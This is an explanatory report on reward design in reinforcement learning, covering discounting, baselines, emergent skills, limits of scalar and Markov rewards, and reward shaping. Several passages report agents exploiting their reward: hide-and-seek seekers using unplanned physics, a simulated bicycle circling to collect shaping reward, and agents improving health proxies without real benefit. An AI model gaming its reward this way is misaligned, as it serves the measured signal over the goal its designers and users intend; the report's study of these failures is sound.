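# How Reward Design Shapes What an Agent Learns: Rewards, Penalties and Learned Behaviour

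## Rewards, penalties and what they do to a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The program receives its score as a stream of numbers called rewards. Reward design means deciding beforehand which events to reward or penalise, and by how much. Nobody tells the program which actions to take. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play board games and video games, robots that walk and grasp, and more recently language models that solve mathematics problems.

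The reward takes up very little of the code but has a very large effect on what the agent learns. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero gets better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two signs, without changing the learning algorithm, makes it get better at losing, so a program that would have mastered Othello instead masters a version in which the aim is to lose.

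### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor, eight steps from a goal. The program that controls the robot is the agent. The robot's position is the state, and its two actions are stepping forward and stepping back. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state; it may be a fixed choice ("always forward") or a set of probabilities. The agent receives a reward of −1 on each step, plus 10 on the step that reaches the goal. One walk from start to goal is an episode.

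The return is the sum of the rewards over time. A robot that walks straight to the goal loses 8 in step penalties and gains 10 for reaching it, for a return of 2. One step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the walk and lowers the return to 0.

Most designers count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by it once for every step of delay:

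G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 1, the straight walk still returns 2. With γ at 0.99 it returns about 1.6, and with γ at 0.9 about −0.9, because the distant reward of 10 has shrunk to 4.8 while the penalties for the early steps are nearly as large as before. Walking is still the robot's best option. If standing still also carries a penalty of 1 per step, doing so for ever returns −10. At γ = 0, however, the robot considers only the next reward, which is −1 in either direction, so it has no basis for choosing the goal over the far end of the corridor.

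In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a study of people who train agents by pressing keys, Knox and Stone (2014) note that the discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when the reward comes from a program. They also point out that the factor applies per step, so even a value close to 1 can discount heavily when steps are short. In one robotics project with 5-millisecond steps, a factor of 0.99 cut a reward one second away to about 13% of its size. They distinguish episodic tasks, which end at the goal, from continuing tasks, in which the agent goes back to the start and later rewards still count towards the return of earlier actions.

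The last term is the value function, the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from a given state. If the robot walks straight to the goal and rewards are not discounted, the correct values are 2 at the start, 3 one step later, and so on up to 9 in the cell beside the goal. The value rises by 1 with each step, even though the reward is −1 in every cell but the last.

The corridor combines a reward with an ongoing penalty, which is one of several common designs. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes others. Some maze tasks give a reward for reaching the goal and zero everywhere else. A simulated mouse earned 1 at the goal, lost 1 whenever it ran into a wall and lost 0.1 each time it did anything else. A program that balanced a pole on a cart received 0 while the pole stayed up and −1 when it fell, so it never received a positive reward.

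### Two ways to learn from a reward

One family of algorithms learns values and acts on them. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The update adds the reward r just received to the discounted estimate for the new state s′, then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that total. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome was better than the old estimate and negative when it was worse.

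Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at 0, corrects each estimate by half the prediction error (α = ½), does not discount, and walks straight to the goal. On the first walk, each of the first seven steps earns −1, which lowers the estimate for the cell the robot is leaving from 0 to −0.5. The last step earns 9, the prize minus the step penalty, which raises the estimate for the cell beside the goal to 4.5. On the second walk, the step into that cell has a prediction error of −1 + 4.5 − (−0.5) = 4, which raises the estimate for the cell two steps from the goal from −0.5 to 1.5. The effect of the prize spreads back one cell per walk. After enough walks, the estimates settle near 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9, and the errors shrink to almost zero. The robot chooses actions by comparing the estimates for the cells it could step into, or by keeping a separate estimate for each action, and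 it occasionally tries something else in case an estimate is wrong.

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the end of the episode and then changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ (in a neural network, its weights). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule, which without discounting reads:

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

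Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. G is the return from that action onwards, η sets the step size, and b is a reference level called the baseline. The action becomes more likely if G is above b and less likely if G is below it. Neither rule requires the agent to want reward, and whether trained agents come to want it is a separate question.

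### What a baseline does

The robot starts three steps from the goal and is equally likely to step forward or back. Walking straight to the goal returns 7, while stepping back once before doing so returns 5. Both returns are positive, so without a baseline the rule raises the probability of whichever action the robot tried, including the wrong one.

The damage is easy to calculate if the policy has a single adjustable number, a preference for forward over back. When both steps are equally likely, the gradient for that number is +½ after a forward step and −½ after a backward one. Leaving η aside, a forward trial moves the preference by 7 × ½ = +3.5, and a backward trial moves it by 5 × (−½) = −2.5. The average change is +0.5, which favours forward, but a few backward trials in a row can teach the robot to retreat. With a baseline of 6 subtracted, a forward trial moves the preference by 1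 × ½ = +0.5, and a backward trial moves it by (−1) × (−½) = +0.5. The average change is still +0.5, but now every trial increases the preference for forward.

In general, subtracting a baseline from the return does not change the average update. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the baseline must not depend on the action taken. It then affects only the variance of the updates, meaning how much they scatter around their average. A good baseline therefore makes learning more efficient, which can decide whether the agent learns anything in the time available when returns are noisy.

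The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) choose the expected reward in the given situation as the baseline. In the example, this is 6, halfway between 7 and 5. A value function estimates this expected reward, so many systems run both kinds of learner together, with one learning values and the other adjusting the policy by the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. This difference is called the advantage, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the benefit of an action relative to what the policy could expect from that state.

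Language-model training often uses a simpler baseline, the average reward of a batch. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual rewards for mathematics problems as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, from which common algorithms subtract the batch average so that the rewards average zero. If six answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.5, so a right answer counts +0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. If only two are right, a right answer counts +1.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The designer chose the same rewards in both cases, but the push on the model from each right or wrong answer differs by a factor of three.

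### Primary rewards and learned values

In the corridor, the designer set the numbers −1 and 10, and the agent worked out the 9 beside the goal and the 2 at the start. The designer's numbers are the primary reward, and the agent's estimates are predictions of it.

Animals show the same division, with evolution as the designer. No animal has to learn that pain is bad or that eating when hungry is good. *Reward Function Design*, the essay with the AlphaZero example, treats these innate drives as the brain's reward function. It places them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that learning from them involves the cortex and basal ganglia. In a reply to a reader, its author acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain runs on reinforcement learning, and that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

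A learner can come to value something that has never been directly followed by a primary reward such as food. Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome because food followed it. His assistant then showed the dog a black square, followed by the metronome but no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square, even though the square had never come before a meal. People work for money for much the same reason. Learned values fade if the reward stops. If food no longer follows the metronome, the dog stops responding to the sound, just as the robot's learned value of 9 would fade if someone removed the reward from the goal. The liking for food itself does not depend on predicting another reward.

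### Four terms from psychology

Psychologists named these ideas before computer scientists did, and the two fields' terms do not match. In the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's scheme, "reinforcement" makes a behaviour more frequent and "punishment" makes it less frequent. "Positive" means that something is added after the behaviour, and "negative" means that something is taken away.

| Term | What follows the behaviour | Example |
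|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | Something pleasant arrives | A rat presses a lever, gets food, and presses more often |
| Negative reinforcement | Something unpleasant stops | A drug eases someone's withdrawal symptoms, and they take it again |
| Positive punishment | Something unpleasant arrives | A child touches a hot stove, gets burnt, and keeps away from it |
| Negative punishment | Something pleasant stops | A teenager comes home late, loses the use of the car, and is on time the next week |

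Negative reinforcement thus *strengthens* behaviour by bringing relief. Machine-learning papers often use the phrase to mean the opposite. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use it in their title for training that lowers the probability of wrong answers, which Skinner would have called punishment. The meaning of "reward" has changed too. Knox and Stone remark that in artificial intelligence it covers both positive and negative feedback.

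The sign of a reward also doesn't determine which behaviourist term applies. Tomasik observes that a negative reward can act as either positive punishment or negative reinforcement, and he avoids the behaviourist terms for that reason. The corridor robot's penalty of 1 per step does both. It punishes stepping backwards, which leads to more penalties, and reinforces walking to the goal, which ends them.

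### Three meanings of "negative"

Even without the psychologists' terms, "negative reward" can mean a number below zero, a number lower than the agent had learned to expect, or no reward where one usually came. The trained robot, whose estimate for the cell beside the goal is 9, shows how much these meanings differ.

Each step along the corridor brings a reward of −1, but this doesn't change the robot's estimates because they already account for it. For example, stepping from a cell worth 8 into one worth 9 gives a prediction error of −1 + 9 − 8 = 0. The agent learns nothing from a penalty it fully expects, although the penalty still counts in the return and makes the short route the best one. The position of zero on the reward scale has limited importance for a learner that compares rewards with a baseline, but adding the same constant to every reward can change the best behaviour when the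 agent has some control over when the episode ends.

Suppose the designer then cuts the prize from 10 to 6. The last step now earns a reward of 5, which is still positive, but the prediction error is 5 − 9 = −4. The estimate for that cell falls, and over later walks the estimates for the cells before it fall too. A policy-gradient learner with a baseline of 9 would make the last step less likely after receiving this reward.

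If the robot reaches the goal and finds no prize, the prediction error is −1 − 9 = −10, the largest of the three cases, even though the designer has added no penalty and the reward for the step itself is still −1. Dopamine neurons in the brain respond similarly. They fire at a steady background rate, and Tomasik reports that their firing drops below that rate when an expected reward fails to come. For an untrained robot, whose estimates are all still 0, reaching the same empty goal would produce an error of only −1, the same as any other step.

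When the reward comes from a person, the effect of withholding it also depends on what the agent expects. Knox and Stone imagine a trainer who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every move in her direction and staying silent otherwise. In their software, one key sends +1, another sends −1, and a move with no key press is recorded as 0. Early in training, that 0 is neutral because the agent doesn't yet expect anything better. Once the agent has learned to expect +1 for nearly every move, a 0 is one point less than it expects, whether or not the trainer meant it as criticism.

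## How one simple reward can produce narrow or rich behaviour

A robot rewarded for reaching a prize at the end of an empty corridor can learn very little, because stepping forward is always the right move. If the designer adds locked doors, stairs and a rival robot, the same reward favours a robot that can open doors, climb and outrun the rival. The robot needs these skills to reach the prize, even though the designer hasn't rewarded any of them directly.

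*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. It proposes that these abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. If this is right, a designer who wants a broadly capable agent needs a demanding environment more than a clever reward.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

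Silver and colleagues claim that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, and that pursuing a goal in a world as complex as the natural one is demanding. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember those places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal the nuts. An agent that collects a great deal of reward in such a world must therefore have these abilities. They conjecture that a powerful enough trial-and-error learner would acquire them in practice.

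The middle step of the argument is close to true by definition. If no agent can earn a high reward without planning, then any agent that earns one can plan. Evidence is needed for the claim that real environments require such abilities, and for the conjecture that learning agents acquire them. Silver and colleagues are cautious about the conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that one can build environments in which learning fails. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that their thesis is too vague to mean much and that they repeat it instead of supporting it.

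The hypothesis concerns abilities that an agent develops even though nobody rewarded them. It is stronger than the claim that a designer can produce almost any single behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving an agent a reward for each object it identifies correctly.

It also implies that the choice of reward matters less than one might think. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and found a company. But this depends on the reward having no upper limit. In the same rich world, an agent that received +1 for its first pebble and nothing afterwards would need to find only one, and would have no reason to learn about tides. A simple reward therefore leads to rich behaviour only if more skill keeps bringing more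 reward.

### Board games, obstacle courses and hide-and-seek

AlphaZero, whose only reward comes when it wins or loses a game, is the main example in *Reward is enough*. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had great trouble joining the parts. AlphaZero found new opening sequences, learned to balance territory against influence, and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same method and reward led to different skills, such as using the mobility of the pieces and keeping the king safe, but a network trained on Go can play only Go. AlphaZero also had the advantages of being given the rules, which let it search ahead, and of playing against itself, which meant its opponent was never far too weak or too strong.

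Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind varied the surroundings more directly in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a humanoid) with a reward mostly for forward speed. Small extra terms discouraged wasteful force and, for some bodies, falling over or drifting off the track. The courses contained randomly placed hurdles, gaps, walls and platforms. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and swerve, although the reward contained no term for any of these movements. They learned faster when the obstacles grew harder along the course. Agents trained on hurdles also coped better with changes in friction or slope than agents trained with the same reward on flat ground.

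In a 2019 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the agents made the task harder for one another. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had a preparation phase at the start, during which neither team received this reward. Agents lost points for straying far outside the play area and earned nothing for touching or moving objects.

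The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. Then the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers responded by using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders began locking the ramps away before building. Much later, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulation's physics allowed but the researchers had not planned. The hiders ended up locking every box first. The whole sequence took hundreds of millions of episodes. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, even though the reward rule stayed fixed at plus or minus 1.

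### A language model rewarded for correct answers

Language models start reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a simulated walker. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the usual terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually 0 until the last token, and the discount factor is usually 1. With a verifiable reward, a program checks the final answer against a known solution or runs tests on the model's code.

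The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a reward in January 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no further training on worked examples of reasoning. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it more often rechecked a step or dropped one approach for another, although neither part of the reward was for rechecking. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, and the reward did not cover clarity.

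Researchers disagree about whether such training creates abilities or draws out those the base model already has. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts reveal rare abilities. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that training made good answers more frequent but lost some of the rarer ones.

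Two other findings from 2025 support the same conclusion. Zichen Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek's base model already rechecked its own work before any reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from behaviours the model already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

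Longer training on more varied problems has produced evidence on the other side. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed at every attempt, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. The many-attempts test also has a flaw, since a model given hundreds of tries can reach the right number by bad reasoning. These results probably mean that short training on familiar problems mostly selects among existing abilities, and that longer training on unfamiliar ones can add to them by combining steps the model could already take. That would put language models closer to AlphaZero than the sceptics allow, though language models have already learned far more before this training begins.

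### When behaviour stays narrow

The rewards in these experiments are about as simple as the one in the corridor, so the difference in outcome must have another cause. Variety in the environment is the best-supported explanation, because Heess and colleagues compared terrains under one reward. An agent can do well on a single fixed course by memorising one sequence of movements, but when the course changes on every attempt, it gets more reward by looking ahead and adjusting.

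Opponents that improve can also keep the agent learning. An agent stops learning from a fixed opponent once it can win every time, and it learns nothing from a much stronger one if every game ends in the same loss. For example, when a policy-gradient learner's baseline has settled at −1, another reward of −1 produces no update. Self-play tends to keep wins and losses mixed. However, the two sides can cycle through the same strategies as each learns to beat the other's latest habit, and self-play broadens only the skills that affect the contest.

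Exploration and prior knowledge work together because an agent can't learn from a success it never has. Suppose a designer samples 16 answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per answer gets at least one right answer in about 15% of such groups. With a 0.01% chance, it does so in about 0.16%. The base model's knowledge therefore determines which problems it can learn from. This is one reason DeepSeek could leave out worked examples, while the designer of an untrained agent with such a sparse reward usually could not.

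The effect of capacity is harder to isolate. DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, and it reached 47% on the 2024 AIME, well below R1-Zero. The smaller model had also learned from different text, so size was not the only difference. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity must keep learning about the part of the world it is in, because a rich world contains more than the agent can store.

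### Rewards for novelty and for internal balance

Designers can also seek breadth by changing the source of the reward. A curiosity reward pays the agent for encountering things it can't yet predict. In the version that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the agent guesses what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake. (This is a mistake about the world, unlike the prediction error earlier in this report, which concerns reward.) A corridor stops paying once the agent can predict it, so the agent moves on. With no points from the game at all, their agent learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

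In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. The agents made progress in many games. They also learned to avoid dying, with no penalty for death, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But when the researchers put a television with randomly changing pictures in a maze and gave the agent a remote control, the agent learned to find the exit much more slowly, because random pictures never become predictable. Curiosity rewards also give no preference to useful discoveries. Baker and colleagues found that agents rewarded for novelty in the hide-and-seek world moved objects about less purposefully than agents with an opponent.

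A homeostatic reward pays for keeping internal quantities near set points, as a body does with temperature, water and energy. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave a mathematical account in 2014. Let the drive D measure how far the body is from its set points, for example by adding up the squared gaps. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 1 unit short of water, so its drive is 3² + 1² = 10. A meal worth one unit lowers the drive to 2² + 1² = 5, for a reward of 5. A drink worth one unit lowers it to 9, for a reward of 1. If the animal has no shortage at all, the same meal pushes its energy one unit too high, and the reward is −1. Because its stores keep draining, the animal has to look after every need in turn rather than repeat one rewarding action, and it benefits from learning where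 to find food before it is hungry.

### Conflicting objectives in one number

Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines several needs into one reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) doubt that this works in general. They accept that one number is enough for some abilities in the hypothesis, such as learning and imitation, but object to using one for conflicting objectives. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, they argue, but the animals it produces have separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. The body uses taste receptors, signals from eating and detectors in the blood just to track salt.

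Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent maximising a weighted sum will never choose some good compromises. Suppose a taxi can take three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, the third route scores 4 overall and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No choice of weights will make the taxi take the third route, although it is the only one that suits a passenger who can't accept a 0 for speed or comfort.

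A strict priority, such as putting safety before speed in every case, causes a different difficulty. Suppose the designer sets the rewards at 10 for a fast trip, 9 for a slow one and −1,000 for a crash. The taxi will still choose the fast road if its risk of a crash is below 1 in 1,010, because the extra point then outweighs the expected loss. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to about one in a million, but no finite penalty removes it.

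The homeostatic reward partly answers this objection because its priorities shift with the state of the body instead of following fixed weights. But the agent can't tell from a reward of 5 whether it has gained food or water. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that records each objective separately can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly if the designer changes the priorities, while an agent that has only received the total has to learn again. They also argue that, even if one number could produce general intelligence, it would be a dangerous way to build it. The section on agents with a separate signal for harm discusses the practical alternative.

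### Two rooms and two colours

The standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning is called Markov, which means it depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and perhaps the next state). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward that picks out exactly those policies. There are counterexamples with only two states and two actions.

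A robot paints two rooms, always in the same order, and can paint each one red or blue. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours. "Red then blue" and "blue then red" are therefore acceptable, and "red then red" and "blue then blue" are not. The designer may choose any reward for each colour in each room, written r₁ for the first room and r₂ for the second. Add up the returns of the two acceptable policies:

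[r₁(red) + r₂(blue)] + [r₁(blue) + r₂(red)]

The returns of the two unacceptable policies contain the same four numbers:

[r₁(red) + r₂(red)] + [r₁(blue) + r₂(blue)]

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return M, each total is 2M. Neither unacceptable policy can earn more than M, so both must earn exactly M, which makes them optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the second room's rewards by the same factor under every policy. Letting the acceptable policies earn different returns doesn't help either. If each of them earned more than both unacceptable policies, their total would be larger, but the two totals are always equal.

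The result also holds when the rooms have no fixed order. Suppose an agent can take action a or b in each of two states. An action is best in a state if taking it allows the highest return available from there. If "a in the first state, b in the second" is optimal from every state, then a is a best action in the first state and b in the second. If the reverse policy is optimal too, both actions are best in both states. Any policy that always takes a best action is optimal, so "a in both" and "b in both" are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues show that the example holds for every discount factor and every rule for moving between the states.

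According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is the complete optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state, with every combination of them permitted. The designer then gives 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because the right direction in one state depends on the direction chosen in others. "Play rock, paper and scissors equally often" also fails as the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes all three moves equally good makes playing rock every time optimal too.

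A reward can express some goals only if the owner allows it to rank some acceptable policies above others. If a robot paints two rooms red or blue and at least one must be red, a reward of 1 per red room ranks every acceptable policy above painting both blue. It also ranks two red rooms above one, so the robot will learn to paint both red, whether or not the owner prefers that.

Failures of this kind are common in small random problems. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want from agents, so these results don't show how often real tasks lack a matching reward. For a given small problem, the researchers provide an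 efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The designer must know the environment to use it, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have none that works in both.

### Conditions on goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards with expressions in a language. A reward of 7, for example, gets its meaning only from the preferences it helps to represent, and two different reward functions can represent the same preferences. This raises the question of which preferences a reward can represent.

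Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This is the strongest form of the first premise of "Reward is enough". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes when the hypothesis holds for a broad class of cases. The paper describes a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. It proves that a Markov reward with a suitable discount can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice.

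| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two outcomes compare as better, worse or equally good | An owner who cannot rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Maximising profit while average pollution stays below a limit |
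| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety with absolute priority over speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Two rooms in different colours |

The last condition is the new one. It amounts to the recursive formula behind every discounted return, in which the worth u of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is

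u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The discount γ(t) may differ from step to step, but it can't be negative. A first step can therefore shrink or remove the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't change which one is better. The painting job requires such a change, because blue is the better choice for the second room if the first is red and the worse choice if the first is blue.

Abel and colleagues gave a second counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case at the outset because the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about histories gives no reason to prefer either.

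How much the five conditions rule out depends on one's view of goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats completeness and continuity as real restrictions because they exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Bowling and colleagues respond to a different objection, that people often violate the axioms in psychological experiments. They point out that expressing a goal is separate from pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly.

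Rewards with several components can express some goals that a single number cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that they can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the painting job, for example, one component can count red rooms and the other blue rooms, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least 1 on both. Both mixed policies pass with 1 and 1, while the others fail with 2 and 0 or 0 and 2. However, Bowling and colleagues note that such goals violate at least one of the axioms.

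### Enlarging the state

Designers can fix the painting job more simply by including the first room's colour in the robot's state when it is in the second room. The second room then becomes two states, one for each colour of the first room, and the reward can be 1 for painting blue in one and 1 for painting red in the other. The theorem still holds, because this is a different problem with three states.

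Expressing an attitude to risk through reward can also require the agent's state to include past events. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the constant total. The agent can only achieve this if it remembers the first number, and once the state contains that number, an ordinary reward is enough.

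*Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that makes such enlargements automatically from a description of the desired history in a formal logic of time. *Reward Machines* (2020) does this with a small device that switches between a few internal states as events happen and gives rewards that depend on its current state. For a coffee delivery, one internal state might mean "no coffee yet" and another "carrying coffee", so that entering the office earns a reward only in the second. Such a machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place.

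In principle, a designer can always go further and include the whole history in the state. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are then enough, with each step's reward equal to the change that step makes to the history's value. But an agent that sees one of two things at each step has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and it will meet almost none of them twice. Enlarging the state therefore lets a reward express more goals but makes learning harder. It also doesn't help with a goal that violates continuity, such as absolute priority for safety.

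Language models are unusual because their state already contains the question and every token of the answer so far. A reward at the end can therefore depend on the whole answer, including whether one part matches another. The number of possible states is enormous, but the models generalise from similar texts. For them, the limits that Abel and colleagues found matter less than where the reward comes from.

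### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton returned to that question in their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that systems trained on human text, and on human opinions of their answers, are approaching the limits of what people already know. A rater who judges a plan before anyone has tried it can't reward an idea they don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience and to receive "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of actions. Their examples include exam results, energy use, the strength of a new material and carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging its recipe.

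One precedent is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated around 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. Mathematics is an easy case for this method because the check is exact and fast. A grounded reward for better health would have to come from slow and noisy measurements of a real person.

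Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward using feedback from the user, rather than fixing one such measurement in advance. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a single reward, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust the network. The reward is still a single number, as in "Reward is enough", but the balance between objectives can change, which meets some of the objections from Vamplew and colleagues. This approach also relies on the user to notice when the reward is wrong. Silver and Sutton expect that people could correct a bad reward gradually, as signs of concern appeared, but they report no experiment that tests this. Heart rate, sleep and steps are also all proxies, and an agent may learn to improve them without making anyone healthier.

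## Adding guidance to a reward without changing the goal

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else can match the designer's aim exactly, but an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for signs of progress, which is called shaping. Shaping can make learning much faster, but the agent may pursue the extra reward instead of the goal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

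Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, and its random early movements would almost never get it to the goal. They therefore rewarded it for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward whenever it was heading towards the goal and was not penalised for the rest of the circle.

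*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the mistake with a few positions in a row. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Suppose the corridor robot, eight steps from its prize of 10, receives the same bonus. It now earns 2 for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by finishing. Human trainers who praise every good move can create the same loop.

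### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential works like height on a hill. Climbing earns a bonus, but going back down costs as much as the climb earned.

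In the corridor, let the potential be −3 times the distance to the prize. It is −24 at the start, −3 in the cell beside the prize and 0 at the prize. Without discounting, a step forward adds 3 to the reward, like the simple bonus, but a step back now subtracts 3 from it.

| | No extra reward | Bonus of 3 for approaching | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
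| One step forward, one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight walk to the prize | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| Walk with one step back on the way | 0 | 27 | 24 |

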